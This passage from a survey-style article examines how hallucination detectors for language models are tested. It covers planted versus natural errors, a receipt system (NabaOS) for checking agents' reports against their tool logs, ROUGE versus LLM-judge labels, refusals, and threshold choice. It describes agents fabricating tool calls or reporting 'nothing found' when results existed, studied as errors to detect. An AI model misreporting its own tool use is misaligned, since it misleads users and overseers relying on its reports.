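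Kwok and colleagues use the same test to argue that the errors themselves are hard to detect. The two Qwen models identified the false answer in both orders for only 38% and 41% of the pairs, and they tended to fail on the same pairs. But the models were tested only on pairs that had survived the filter. Testing them on the discarded pairs as well would have shown how much the filter raised the difficulty.

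Researchers also filter natural errors. For *AgentHallu*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected 693 logs from *AI agents*, systems in which a language model plans a task and calls tools such as search engines. Before people labelled the errors, four language models judged each log, and the researchers dropped every log on which all four agreed. This removes easy cases, along with any that all four models misjudged in the same way.

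Liu and colleagues then ran all four models on the finished test. One of them, GPT-5, had the highest F1 of any model, at 0.70. Three models that the researchers also ran on older datasets, including HaluEval, scored about 18 points lower on AgentHallu. The researchers attribute the drop to long logs and a wider range of errors. The filter must also account for some of it, but nobody has measured how much.

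### Obvious, moderate and subtle changes

Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, planted errors on a much larger scale, in about 42,000 pairs of English and Chinese texts. Their encyclopedia texts, HaluText, have two parts. For HaluReal, language models altered Wikipedia passages and answers to factual questions. For HaluFake, they wrote encyclopedia entries about things that don't exist, such as lunar ceremonies in the "Kingdom of Virell".

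The alterations follow three patterns. *Misattribution* moves a fact from one person, place or organisation to another, *numerical deviation* changes a number or date, and *detail invention* adds something plausible that never happened. Qiu and colleagues chose these patterns after finding that models often get names and numbers wrong in their own writing. Unfortunately, they don't report detection rates for the three patterns separately. They do report them for how noticeable the changes are:

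| Changes in HaluReal | Average recall of 14 models |
|---|---|
| Obvious, such as an Israeli music duo becoming Norwegian | 88% |
| Moderate, such as season 16 of a TV show becoming season 13 | 77% |
| Subtle, such as record number 20-1637 becoming 20-1638 | 82% |

Subtle changes are, surprisingly, easier to detect than moderate ones. This may be because, for subtle examples, the researchers also had a model add invented details to passages it had already altered. In one subtle example about a popular song, five facts are slightly wrong and a sixth change adds a made-up claim about *Variety* magazine. A detector with a 30% chance of noticing each change, independently of the others, would flag this text 88% of the time.

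These averages don't show the many false alarms. The 14 models had an average accuracy of about 65% on HaluReal and an average recall of 82%. If half of the texts were unaltered, as in the full collection, these figures imply that the models flagged roughly half of the unaltered texts (counting "uncertain" as half a flag).

The next table shows English results for six of the models. For HaluReal, the localisation F1 measures whether a model marked the altered words. For HaluAgent, a set of altered agent logs, the last column gives the share of correctly flagged logs in which the model found the first wrong step.

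| Model | HaluReal accuracy | HaluReal localisation F1 | HaluFake flagged | HaluFake "uncertain" | HaluAgent accuracy | First wrong step found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 0.73 | 7% | 93% | 72% | 76% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 82% | 0.60 | 88% | 12% | 72% | 73% |
| GPT-5.4 | 71% | 0.43 | 8% | 92% | 72% | 73% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 72% | 0.47 | 58% | 42% | 66% | 72% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 64% | 0.25 | 41% | 58% | 71% | 70% |
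| Qwen3-8B | 54% | 0.25 | 95% | 2% | 67% | 65% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro did best on HaluReal but flagged only 7% of the fictional entries in HaluFake. It answered "uncertain" for the rest, so it never accepted one as true. Qiu and colleagues count each "uncertain" as half a detection, which gives a recall of 53%. Recall would be 7% if "uncertain" counted as a miss and 100% if it counted as a detection.

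Qwen3-8B flagged 95% of the fictional entries, but HaluFake contains no real entries on which to measure false alarms. Its accuracy on HaluReal was near chance, so it may not be much better at recognising invented things than a model that flags at random.

### Planted mistakes in agents' logs

For HaluAgent, the researchers altered one step in a real agent's log and adjusted the later steps to fit. Average recall was 84% for *perception* errors (misreporting what a tool returned), 82% for *tool-use* errors (such as a wrong search term) and 73% for *planning* errors (basing a plan on something unsupported).

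The models also flagged many unaltered logs. On the Chinese logs, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and another model were exactly 50% accurate and never answered "uncertain", as would happen if they flagged every log. The average accuracy of the 14 models across both languages implies that they flagged around 60% of the unaltered logs.

The detection rate for planning errors may also be low because some of them aren't clearly errors. In one example, an agent is looking for a film with an Australian actor, and the planted "hallucination" is a decision to check Australian productions first, which a reasonable person might also do. When Qiu and colleagues checked samples by hand, 98% of the alterations in HaluText were valid, but only 92% of those in the English agent logs and 84% in the Chinese ones. Annotators likewise confirmed a factual error in only 86% of a MedFabric sample, so some planted errors may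 be mislabeled.

### Checking an agent's report against its log

When an agent says "you have three emails from Alice", a detector can check the claim against what the email program returned, without knowing anything about Alice. In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, Basu (2026) built a system called NabaOS that does this.

Whenever the agent calls a tool, the software that runs the agent writes a *receipt* with the tool's name, the number of results and key facts such as senders or prices. It signs the receipt with a key that the language model can't access, so the model can't forge receipts. The model then writes its report and tags each claim with the receipt that supports it, or marks it as an inference. NabaOS looks up the receipts and flags claims that don't match. It checks claims against the receipts only, so a claim that correctly repeats a tool's mistake passes.

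Basu planted 1,200 errors, 200 of each type, in simulated reports in four languages, and added 600 reports without errors. For comparison, he tested *self-consistency*, a form of resampling that compares only two answers, and a trained classifier.

| Planted error | NabaOS | Self-consistency | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated tool call | 94.2% | 38% | 65% |
| "Nothing found" when there were results | 91.3% | 35% | 60% |
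| Wrong fact | 89.1% | 41% | 68% |
| Wrong count | 87.6% | 52% | 71% |
| Inference stated as fact | 82.3% | 55% | 72% |
| Fabricated source | 78.4% | 48% | 58% |
| *False positive rate, all reports without errors* | 4% | 12% | 10% |

Basu gives false positive rates only for each method as a whole. A correct report has no error type, so it is unclear what a rate by type would mean, but he could have reported how often each *check* raised a false alarm. NabaOS wrongly flagged about 24 of the 600 correct reports. If most of these false alarms came from the check on sources, that check is weak both at detecting errors and at avoiding false alarms, and the check on tool calls is even better than the published rates suggest.

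The detection rates call for some caution. The six rates for NabaOS average 87%, but Basu's headline figure is 91%. The two should match, because each type has the same number of errors. None of the six rates corresponds to a whole number of cases out of 200, either. They could be averages over several runs, but Basu doesn't mention repeated runs.

The high detection rate for fabricated tool calls is also partly due to how Basu planted them. He inserted references to tool calls with nonexistent identifiers, which NabaOS checks for. In a natural fabrication, an agent might instead write "I also checked your calendar" without any identifier, or attach the receipt from an unrelated search. Basu acknowledges that real hallucinations may be subtler than his planted ones.

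### Which type is hardest

The order of error types from easiest to hardest to detect is nearly reversed between self-consistency and NabaOS. Fabricated tool calls and false reports of "nothing found" are the easiest errors for NabaOS and the hardest for self-consistency. Inferences stated as facts are the easiest for self-consistency and the second hardest for NabaOS. Agents' fabricated tool calls are therefore easy to detect only if the detector can read the log.

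MedFabric and Basu's test both include wrong numbers. In MedFabric, a language model given a medical passage caught 77% of them. In Basu's test, NabaOS caught 88% and self-consistency caught 52%. These rates were measured on different texts and at different false positive rates, but within Basu's test, NabaOS and self-consistency differ by 36 points on wrong counts, while NabaOS's rates for its best and worst error types differ by only 16.

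How well a detector can catch invented things depends heavily on whether its evidence is complete. NabaOS's log has a receipt for every tool call, so a missing receipt proves that the call never happened. A medical passage or a model's memory of Wikipedia is never complete in this way. If the Kingdom of Virell is missing from a model's memory, it may be invented or merely obscure, so "uncertain" is a sensible answer. The earlier finding that invented facts are easier to detect than altered ones may therefore hold only when a detector can treat a fact's absence from its sources as evidence that it was invented.

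The ranking of error types changes again when the errors occur naturally. In AgentHallu, five proprietary models located the responsible step for 55% of reasoning errors and 27% of planning errors, but only 12% of tool-use errors. In HaluAgent, planning errors were the hardest to locate. Part of the difference comes from the definitions. AgentHallu's tool-use errors include cases where an agent failed to call a tool it needed, which leaves no wrong words to find. HaluAgent's planted tool errors don't include such omissions.

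### Do results on planted errors carry over?

For encyclopedia text, planted errors can be useful for ranking models. Qiu and colleagues ran their 14 models on 400 texts from datasets that they treat as natural hallucinations, and accuracy there correlated strongly with accuracy on the planted errors (0.95 in English and 0.87 in Chinese). But the correlation would be just as high if every model's accuracy were 30 points lower on natural errors, so it doesn't show that detection rates carry over from planted errors to natural ones. It also doesn't show that the error types would rank in the same order.

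On the agent tests HaluAgent and AgentHallu, models' recall correlated at 0.87, but their accuracy correlated at only 0.17. Some models probably flag errors more readily than others on any log, which would raise their recall on both tests. The ability to tell good logs from bad ones apparently didn't carry over from one test to the other, though AgentHallu's difficulty filter may have weakened the correlation in accuracy.

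Planted errors could make resampling and token probabilities look better than they are on natural errors, because both methods rely on a model's own uncertainty. If someone changes 1852 to 1854 in a correct biography of Lovelace, a model that has learned the correct date will give "1854" a low probability and will rarely repeat it when asked again. When the model generates "1854" itself, it may assign that date a high probability.

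Natural errors have their own drawback, since they can be hard to separate. *OptArgus* (2026), which tests detectors on mathematical models that language models write for planning problems, notes that one natural output can contain several interacting errors. Experts struggled to assign the finer error types consistently in such cases, so the natural part of the benchmark uses only broad categories. Planted errors may be the only practical way to get large samples of fine-grained types, even if the resulting detection rates are too high or too low.

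Detectors trained on planted errors have a mixed record. Qiu and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models on errors they had planted, which improved results on their own test set but worsened them on English texts and agent logs from other benchmarks. *HalluPeer* reports a better result for a detector trained only on planted errors. It found all 20 natural hallucinations in the NeurIPS reviews, although with so few cases its true recall could be as low as 84%. Its false positive rate was 22%, so it flagged about 250 reviews without a hallucination, and only about 7% of its flags were right.

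## Who decides what is false: word overlap, language-model judges and people

Most tests of detectors on question answering use an existing set of questions with short reference answers. A language model answers the questions, and an automatic rule compares each answer with its reference and labels it correct or hallucinated. The detector scores the answers without access to the references, and the testers compute its AUROC against the labels.

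An automatic rule labels the answers because there are too many to label by hand. In *The Illusion of Progress*, Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025) had two models each answer about 11,600 questions under two prompts, producing over 46,000 answers. But if the rule mislabels some answers, a detector can get a higher AUROC by making the same mistakes.

### Counting shared words

The traditional rule uses *ROUGE*, a family of measures from 2004 for comparing machine-written summaries with human ones. The usual version, ROUGE-L, is based on the longest word sequence that the two texts share. If this sequence has $\ell$ words, the answer has $m$ and the reference has $n$, then precision is $\ell/m$, recall is $\ell/n$, and their harmonic mean is

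$$\text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{2\ell}{m+n}$$

Extra words lower this score, but the MedFabric filter did not penalize them because it used only the recall part. Janiak and colleagues label an answer hallucinated if it scores below 0.3, and other researchers use 0.5.

Suppose the question is who won the 1944 Nobel Prize in Chemistry and the reference is "Otto Hahn":

| Answer | Shared words | ROUGE-L | Label at 0.3 |
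|---|---|---|---|
| Otto Hahn | 2 | 1.00 | correct |
| Otto Stern | 1 | 0.50 | correct |
| The German chemist Hahn won it for discovering nuclear fission | 1 | 0.17 | hallucinated |

Stern was a physicist who won a different prize, but he shares a first name with Hahn. The ten-word answer fails even though it is correct.

Length alone can make an answer fail. Even if an answer contains the whole reference, it reaches a threshold $\tau$ only if

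$$m \le n\,\frac{2-\tau}{\tau}$$

With a threshold of 0.3 and a one-word reference, the word-overlap method labels every answer longer than five words as hallucinated. In an example from Janiak and colleagues, the question is when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, and the reference is "1813". The model gives that year in a twelve-word sentence, which scores 0.15 and so falls below the threshold.

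### Replacing ROUGE with a judge

The main alternative is an LLM judge. Janiak and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini the question, the reference and the answer, and asked it to label the answer "correct", "incorrect" or "refuse". They then had three people label 200 of Mistral-7B's answers to questions from NQ-Open, a set of real Google queries.

The following counts match the published precision, recall and kappa. People considered 70 of the 200 answers wrong, including refusals. ROUGE and the judge each flagged 67 of those 70, but ROUGE also flagged 100 of the 130 correct answers, while the judge flagged 24. Agreement with the human labels, measured by kappa, was 0.14 for ROUGE and 0.72 for the judge, compared with 0.80 between the annotators.

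These error rates don't apply to NQ-Open in general, because the researchers picked answers on which ROUGE and the judge disagreed. (They can't have disagreed on all 200, since both flagged at least 64 of the same hallucinations.) The two still differ widely on the full set of NQ-Open questions, where Mistral answered 7.8% correctly by ROUGE's labels and 39.0% by the judge's.

The next table shows how this affects detectors' average AUROC over three question sets, for answers from Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, both from 2024. Length-normalised entropy averages token-level uncertainty over several sampled answers. EigenScore measures how much the hidden states of the sampled answers differ, while eRank and LogDet measure the spread of a single answer's hidden states.

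| Detector | Llama, ROUGE | Llama, judge | Mistral, ROUGE | Mistral, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| EigenScore | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| eRank | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| LogDet | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| *Number of words or tokens in the answer* | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.91 | 0.64 |

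The ranking of the detectors also changes. On Llama's answers, eRank is the best of the six detectors by ROUGE's labels but fourth best by the judge's. Janiak and colleagues, who adapted eRank for hallucination detection themselves, present it as an example of how ROUGE can mislead detector developers. On Mistral's answers, the AUROCs from the two sets of labels had a correlation of 0.55 across detectors and question sets.

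Answer length, in the last row, explains much of this. It beats every detector when ROUGE supplies the labels, because ROUGE marks long answers wrong almost automatically. EigenScore's correlation with length is 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral, so much of its success under ROUGE may come from length too. In another experiment, repeating sentences in Mistral's answers without changing any facts raised AUROC on NQ-Open from 0.85 to 0.96.

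Answer length still detects wrong answers fairly well when the judge supplies the labels. When the prompt included five sample questions with short answers, the average length of ten sampled answers had an AUROC of 0.71 on Mistral, better than every detector except semantic entropy (0.73). Length compared less well on Llama, with 0.72 against 0.77. Wrong answers do tend to be longer in these tests, so a new detector should at least perform better than a word count.

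The paper's headline figure, a drop of up to 45.9%, needs more caution. It comes from perplexity on Mistral's NQ-Open answers, where AUROC fell from 0.852 to 0.584. Janiak and colleagues divided the difference by the lower number; relative to the starting value, the drop is 31%. The 0.852 is also inconsistent with perplexity's published AUPRC of 0.66. ROUGE labels 92% of these answers hallucinated, so random guessing would have an AUPRC of 0.92, and a detector with an AUROC of 0.85 can't be that far below chance. Since none of the published AUROCs is below 0.5, perhaps the researchers reversed any score that ranked the answers backwards. Perplexity would do so here because Mistral's longer answers tended to have lower perplexity.

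Swapping ROUGE for another similarity measure doesn't help. With no sample answers in the prompt, Janiak and colleagues compared five automatic metrics with the judge's labels, and ROUGE had the highest AUROC (0.88 for Llama and 0.83 for Mistral). BERTScore, which compares embeddings instead of exact words, had 0.77 and 0.73. So ROUGE ranks answers fairly well in this setting, and a good part of the error comes from using 0.3 as the cutoff.

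### What the judge is told to look for

A judge also needs a definition of hallucination. Valjakka and colleagues measured how much the choice of definition matters, using the faithfulness and factuality formulas from the first section. They collected answers from Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B to 300 questions from TriviaQA, HotpotQA and TruthfulQA. One person labelled all 900 answers for factuality, consulting Wikipedia or the web when the reference wasn't enough, and marked 401 as hallucinated. A second person labelled 300 of the answers and agreed with the first on 90%, with a kappa of 0.81.

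Seven LLM judges then labelled the same answers. Under the faithfulness prompt, they had to flag any claim that the reference doesn't support and ignore outside knowledge. Under the factuality prompt, a detail missing from the reference was not a hallucination if it was true. The rates below come from adding up the published counts for the three answering models. A "miss" is an answer that the person marked as hallucinated but the judge marked as correct.

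| Judge | Faithfulness prompt, false positives | Faithfulness prompt, misses | Factuality prompt, false positives | Factuality prompt, misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 76% | 1% | 15% | 12% |
| GPT-5-mini | 51% | 4% | 12% | 16% |
| GPT-5-nano | 34% | 12% | 13% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17% | 11% | 11% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56% | 12% | 19% | 30% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 36% | 15% | 10% | 34% |
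| Llama-3-8B | 43% | 27% | 5% | 65% |

With the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5.4 flagged 144 of Mistral's 147 correct answers. Yet it was arguably following its instructions better than any other judge, because Mistral's answers were long, the references were short, and nearly every answer contained something that the reference didn't support. Claude Opus 4.7 came much closer to the human labels, apparently by applying the instruction less literally. Valjakka and colleagues don't identify the cause of the difference.

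They checked that the definition, rather than the length or layout of the prompt, was responsible. With GPT-5-mini, the factuality prompt had a kappa with the human labels of 0.71 in a short version and 0.74 in a structured one, while the faithfulness prompt had 0.41 and 0.31. Deleting the extra material from a set of answers cut the false positive rate under the faithfulness prompt from 53% to 23%.

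The choice of prompt limits the recall that an accurate detector can score. With the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5.4 labelled 778 answers as hallucinated, including 397 of the 401 real hallucinations. A detector that agreed with the human annotator on every answer would therefore have a measured recall of 397/778, or 51%. With the factuality prompt, it would be 354/430, or 82%. A detector that only flagged long answers would score higher under the faithfulness prompt, for much the same reason as under ROUGE.

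Valjakka and colleagues also tested rules that don't use an LLM judge. An *entailment model*, which is trained to decide whether one text implies another, flagged 94% of the correct answers and missed 1% of the hallucinations. This is a purer case of the faithfulness problem, because a short reference like "Paris" can't imply a whole sentence about Paris. BERTScore flagged 29% of the correct answers and missed 31% of the hallucinations.

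ROUGE-L flagged only 13% of the correct answers here but missed 49% of the hallucinations, which seems to contradict Janiak and colleagues. The results differ because Valjakka and colleagues tuned the threshold to match the human labels, and it ended up between 0.03 and 0.07 instead of 0.3. At 0.07, a correct answer to a question with a one-word reference can be 27 words long and still pass, but many wrong answers that share a word with the reference pass too. No threshold accepts all the long correct answers and also rejects these wrong ones.

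The better judges come close to human reliability only on short answers. Using the factuality prompt, GPT-5.4, GPT-5-mini and Claude Opus 4.7 disagreed with the human annotator on 4% to 5% of answers with at most 32 tokens, and on 18% to 19% of complete answers with 96 tokens or more. A longer answer has more details that could be false, and a single false one changes the label. The study covers short-reference questions, so it provides little evidence about whole biographies, where disagreement would probably be higher still.

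### A good metric on one dataset

Even a rule that agrees with people on one dataset may not agree with them on another. In *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, a study from Apple and the University of Southern California, Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared several hallucination metrics with existing labels on five sets of responses. Three of the sets, called Begin, contain chatbot replies that were supposed to be based on a supplied text.

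The table shows four of the metrics. GPT-4 acted as a judge. Critic is a classifier trained on dialogues. Q² generates questions about a response and checks whether the source gives the same answers. UniEval's consistency score comes from a trained evaluation model. The first two columns show weighted F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for hallucinated and correct responses, weighted by how common each is. The last two columns show AUPRC, so they can't be compared with the F1 columns.

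| Responses | GPT-4 (F1) | Critic (F1) | Q² (AUPRC) | UniEval (AUPRC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Begin, CMU | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| Begin, TC | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| Begin, WoW | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.43 |
| HaluEval, dialogue | 0.74 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.39 |
| HaluEval, questions | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.82 | 0.36 |

GPT-4 is the most consistent. Critic beats it on two of the Begin sets but does about as well as guessing on HaluEval. Kulkarni and colleagues attribute Critic's good results to its training on dialogues, but that can't fully explain the gap, since one of the HaluEval sets also consists of dialogues. Another difference is that ChatGPT was instructed to write HaluEval's false responses, so the HaluEval rows measure whether a metric can find planted errors more than whether it agrees with people.

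UniEval's AUPRC of 0.65 on the first two sets is probably not evidence that it can detect hallucinations. Kulkarni and colleagues give 0.50 as the chance level for AUPRC, but chance equals the base rate, and they note that the labels in these two sets are skewed. At the threshold that maximised its weighted F1, UniEval flagged every response in both sets. Its flags therefore overlapped with those of GPT-4 and Critic on most of the hallucinations, which Kulkarni and colleagues call a mirage.

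### "I don't know" and other hard cases

An answer like "I don't know" contains no false statement, but it doesn't match the reference either. Janiak and colleagues count refusals as hallucinations. *CHORD* (Deng, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a study of detectors that carry over from one model to another, labels an answer truthful if it matches the reference or openly abstains, and hallucinated otherwise. Valjakka and colleagues also don't count refusals as hallucinations.

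Counting refusals as hallucinations can change the base rate a lot. With sample answers in the prompt, Llama-3.1-8B refused 924 of the 4,150 questions that Janiak and colleagues took from the SQuAD dataset, and the judge considered 18% of its answers correct. The hallucination rate is therefore 82% if refusals count and about 59% if they don't.

The way refusals are labelled can also change whether a detector is scored as right or wrong. If a model gives the same refusal ten times, its semantic entropy is 0 and the detector does not flag it. Deng and colleagues would count this as a true negative, but Janiak and colleagues would count it as a missed hallucination. Kulkarni and colleagues had a similar problem with the Gemma models, which often refused to answer. The refusals had little in common with the source text, so they scored poorly on a similarity metric, although GPT-4 and Critic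 rated them well.

HalluLens avoids the problem by reporting refusals separately. Evaluations of detectors could similarly leave refusals out of the AUROC and report their number. This seems better than either label, because a user can recognize a refusal without a detector.

Partly correct answers are harder to judge, and they matter more for structured-entity errors. Valjakka and colleagues give the example of answering "Paris, founded in 1887" when asked for the capital of France. Their annotators mark the answer as hallucinated because the date is false. It scores 0.4 on ROUGE-L, so it passes at a threshold of 0.3. The judge used by Janiak and colleagues would probably pass it too, since its sample cases only test whether the main answer matches the reference. If a detector flagged the false date, both methods would then count that as a false positive.

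Outdated references cause errors in the other direction. In the benchmark annotation mentioned in the first section, 20 EU states use the euro, but Bulgaria became the 21st in January 2026. A model that now answers "21" is right, but every rule described here, including the human protocol of Valjakka and colleagues, would mark that answer wrong. For questions whose answers change, testers need to date the references and recheck them before each use.

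Some claims can't be checked. Suppose a model correctly says that Ada Lovelace died in 1852 and adds that she had stopped publishing because Babbage resented her success. The reference contains only the year. The factuality rule would probably label the claim about Babbage, a semantic fabrication, as correct because nothing shows that it is false. The faithfulness rule would label it hallucinated, and methods that check claims against web searches or databases usually label unconfirmed claims the same way. None of these rules can distinguish an invented motive from a real but poorly documented one, so it may be more honest to give such claims a separate label.

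### When the judge and the detector are wrong together

LLM judges can label tens of thousands of answers more cheaply than any team of annotators could, and on short answers the best ones agree with a person nearly as well as a second person does. In the Valjakka study, Claude Opus 4.7 had a kappa of 0.81 with the main annotator on answers that weren't cut off by the length limit, compared with 0.83 for the second annotator. The gap was wider on answers that were cut off, where the kappas were 0.58 and 0.75.

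A tester needs to know whether the judge's mistakes are independent of the detector's, as well as how often the judge agrees with people. Ignoring false positives, suppose a judge catches 88 of 100 hallucinations, about the rate for GPT-5.4 with the factuality prompt, and a detector catches 80. If their misses are unrelated, the detector's recall against the judge's labels will still be about 80%. But if the detector misses all 12 that the judge misses, its measured recall will be 80/88, or 91%, eleven points above its true recall.

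This should happen most often with details that are not in the reference. If the reference names the winner of a prize, the judge needs hardly any knowledge of chemistry to check that name. If the answer adds a false year of birth, the judge can check it only against what it learned in training, and a detector built on a similar model, trained on similar text, may well have learned the same wrong year.

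In the Valjakka data, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B each judged their own answers as well as those of other models, which allows a rough check of whether judges favour their own answers. With the factuality prompt, Llama missed 63% of its own hallucinations, 51% of Gemma's and 76% of Mistral's. Gemma missed 33% of its own, 28% of Llama's and 40% of Mistral's. Neither model's miss rate was highest for its own hallucinations, though both models are small and a few years old.

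Judges may share some mistakes. Under the factuality definition, the commercial judges agreed more with each other (average kappa 0.78) than with the human annotator (about 0.71). But the annotator could also have made mistakes that several judges avoided, since a second annotator disagreed with the first on 29 of 300 answers. To distinguish these explanations, someone would have to recheck the answers on which the judges agree with each other but not with the first annotator.

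Valjakka and colleagues recommend first testing any automatic labeller on a small set of human labels, with the annotators using the definition that the benchmark is meant to measure. A small set can show that a judge flags three quarters of the correct answers, but it can't measure a good judge's error rate precisely. If a judge wrongly flags 11 of 100 correct answers, the 95% confidence interval for its false positive rate is about 6% to 19%. The testers should also score the detector on the human labels to check whether it shares errors with the judge. If its AUROC is clearly higher on the judge's labels for the same answers, the two are probably making some of the same mistakes.

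## Choosing a threshold and comparing detectors under one protocol

Even with perfect labels, the rule that testers use to pick a threshold can change a detector's reported rate a lot. Here is an invented detector that scores 1,000 items, of which 800 are correct, 160 are structured-entity errors and 40 are semantic fabrications:

| Score | Correct items | Entity errors | Semantic fabrications | Hallucinated share of row |
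|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 to 1 | 16 (2%) | 64 (40%) | 4 (10%) | 81% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 48 (6%) | 48 (30%) | 8 (20%) | 54% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 96 (12%) | 24 (15%) | 10 (25%) | 26% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 160 (20%) | 16 (10%) | 10 (25%) | 14% |
| 0 to 0.2 | 480 (60%) | 8 (5%) | 8 (20%) | 3% |

### Rules for picking the threshold

One common rule is to try every threshold on the test set and keep the one with the highest F1. Among the row boundaries in this table, 0.6 has the highest F1, at 0.64, with a recall of 62% and a false positive rate of 8%. The best-F1 figures for HalluEntity came from this rule. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) also use it in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, but acknowledge that it may overstate F1.

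A fairer version finds the best threshold on separate validation data and keeps it for the test. This works well only if the two sets are alike. If the base rate fell from 20% to 2%, the best threshold for the invented detector would move from 0.6 to 0.8, and keeping 0.6 would give an F1 of 0.22 instead of 0.29. Chen and colleagues avoided validation thresholds because their validation and test sets had different base rates. But people who use a detector on new text face the same mismatch, so a realistic test should probably include it.

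Testers can also fix the false positive rate. They look only at correct items and set the threshold so that, say, 8% of them score above it. Neither the base rate nor the mix of error types affects this threshold, which makes the rule well suited to comparing types of error. It does need plenty of correct items. If 5 out of 100 score above the threshold, the 95% confidence interval for the false positive rate is about 2% to 11%. (Conformal calibration, described earlier, fixes recall instead and lets the false positive rate vary.)

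### What a miss costs

None of these rules considers how much harm a miss does compared with a false alarm. Let $p$ be the probability that an item is hallucinated, $C_{FA}$ the cost of a false alarm and $C_M$ the extra cost of missing an error instead of catching it. Flagging the item has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,C_{FA}$, and leaving it unflagged has an expected cost of $p\,C_M$. Flagging is cheaper when

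$$(1-p)\,C_{FA} < p\,C_M \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{C_{FA}}{C_{FA}+C_M}$$

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is $1/(1+9)$, or 0.1.

With the invented detector, a threshold of 0.1 means flagging every row in which more than 10% of items are hallucinated. This includes every row except the lowest, so the detector should flag all scores above 0.2. It would then miss 16 errors and raise 320 false alarms. Counting each miss as nine false alarms, the total is $16 \times 9 + 320 = 464$. The best-F1 threshold of 0.6 would give a total of 748, because it misses 76 errors.

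The rule works only with *calibrated* probabilities, meaning, for example, that 10% of the items with a score of 0.1 are hallucinated. The invented detector's scores aren't calibrated, and applying the 0.1 threshold directly to them would also flag the upper half of the lowest row. If scores are spread evenly within that row, this adds 240 false alarms, catches 8 more errors and raises the total cost to 632. The usual remedy is to take a labelled sample and replace each score with the share of hallucinations among sampled items with similar scores.

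*Expected calibration error* is the average gap between a detector's scores and the actual share of hallucinations. It is about 0.12 for the invented detector. *HalluScan*, a benchmark from May 2026, reports 0.19 for the best-calibrated of its six detectors and 0.47 for the worst, an LLM judge, although its small samples probably inflate these figures. Using such poorly calibrated scores as probabilities in the cost rule would be a mistake.

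Calibration also depends on the base rate. At a base rate of 2%, only about 9% of the items scoring between 0.6 and 0.8 would be hallucinated, instead of 54%. With the same costs, it would then be worth flagging only scores above 0.8.

### One threshold, two detection rates

At a threshold of 0.6, the invented detector catches 70% of the entity errors but only 30% of the semantic fabrications. If $w$ is the share of hallucinations that are entity errors, the pooled detection rate is

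$$\text{recall} = w \cdot 0.70 + (1-w) \cdot 0.30$$

This gives 62% for the 160 entity errors and 40 fabrications in the table. With 40 entity errors and 160 fabrications, it would be 38%. Results for the trained detector HAD imply a similar swing between invented entities and wrong facts.

The effect is harder to spot if the testers pick a new best-F1 threshold for each mix:

| | 160 entity errors, 40 fabrications | 40 entity errors, 160 fabrications |
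|---|---|---|
| Best-F1 threshold | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Recall, entity errors | 70% | 85% |
| Recall, semantic fabrications | 30% | 55% |
| Pooled recall | 62% | 61% |
| False positive rate | 8% | 20% |
| AUROC | 0.86 | 0.77 |

The lower threshold catches more of both types of hallucination, and the false positive rate more than doubles, but the pooled detection rate hardly changes. A reader therefore can't see the effect of the mix from the pooled rate alone. AUROC also changes with the mix, because it is a weighted average over the two types (0.90 for entity errors and 0.74 for fabrications).

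It might help to use one threshold for names and dates and another for explanatory claims. The threshold can't depend on whether an item is an entity error or a fabrication, because the detector doesn't know which items are errors. Testers would then need to measure two false positive rates, one on correct names and dates and one on correct explanations.

### OpenHalDet: the same answers for every detector

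Published AUROCs also differ because researchers use different models, prompts and questions. *OpenHalDet* (June 2026) removes these differences by giving every detector the same generated answers, the same five extra samples per question, the same labels and the same split into training, validation and test data. It covers 16 detectors, of which three use only text, five use token probabilities and eight use the model's internal states. The 17 datasets include trivia questions, summaries, mathematics, code and tool calls. Four open-weight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters generated answers for all 17 datasets, and Llama-3.3-70B did so for seven.

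These selected AUROCs for Llama-3.1-8B include the best detector's score on each task shown. SAPLMA, MIND and PRISM are classifiers trained on hidden states, and this version of SelfCheckGPT compares samples by their embeddings.

| Detector | Questions | Retrieved documents | Summaries | Maths | Code | Tool calls | Multilingual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.83 | 0.69 |
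| SelfCheckGPT | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| EigenScore | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| SAPLMA | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.93 | 0.68 |
| MIND | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| PRISM | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.61 |

Five detectors each rank first on at least one task. EigenScore ranks last on summaries and first on code. Rankings also change with the model that wrote the answers. On retrieved documents, PRISM beats MIND 0.80 to 0.65 with Llama-3.1-8B but loses 0.60 to 0.79 with Qwen3-8B.

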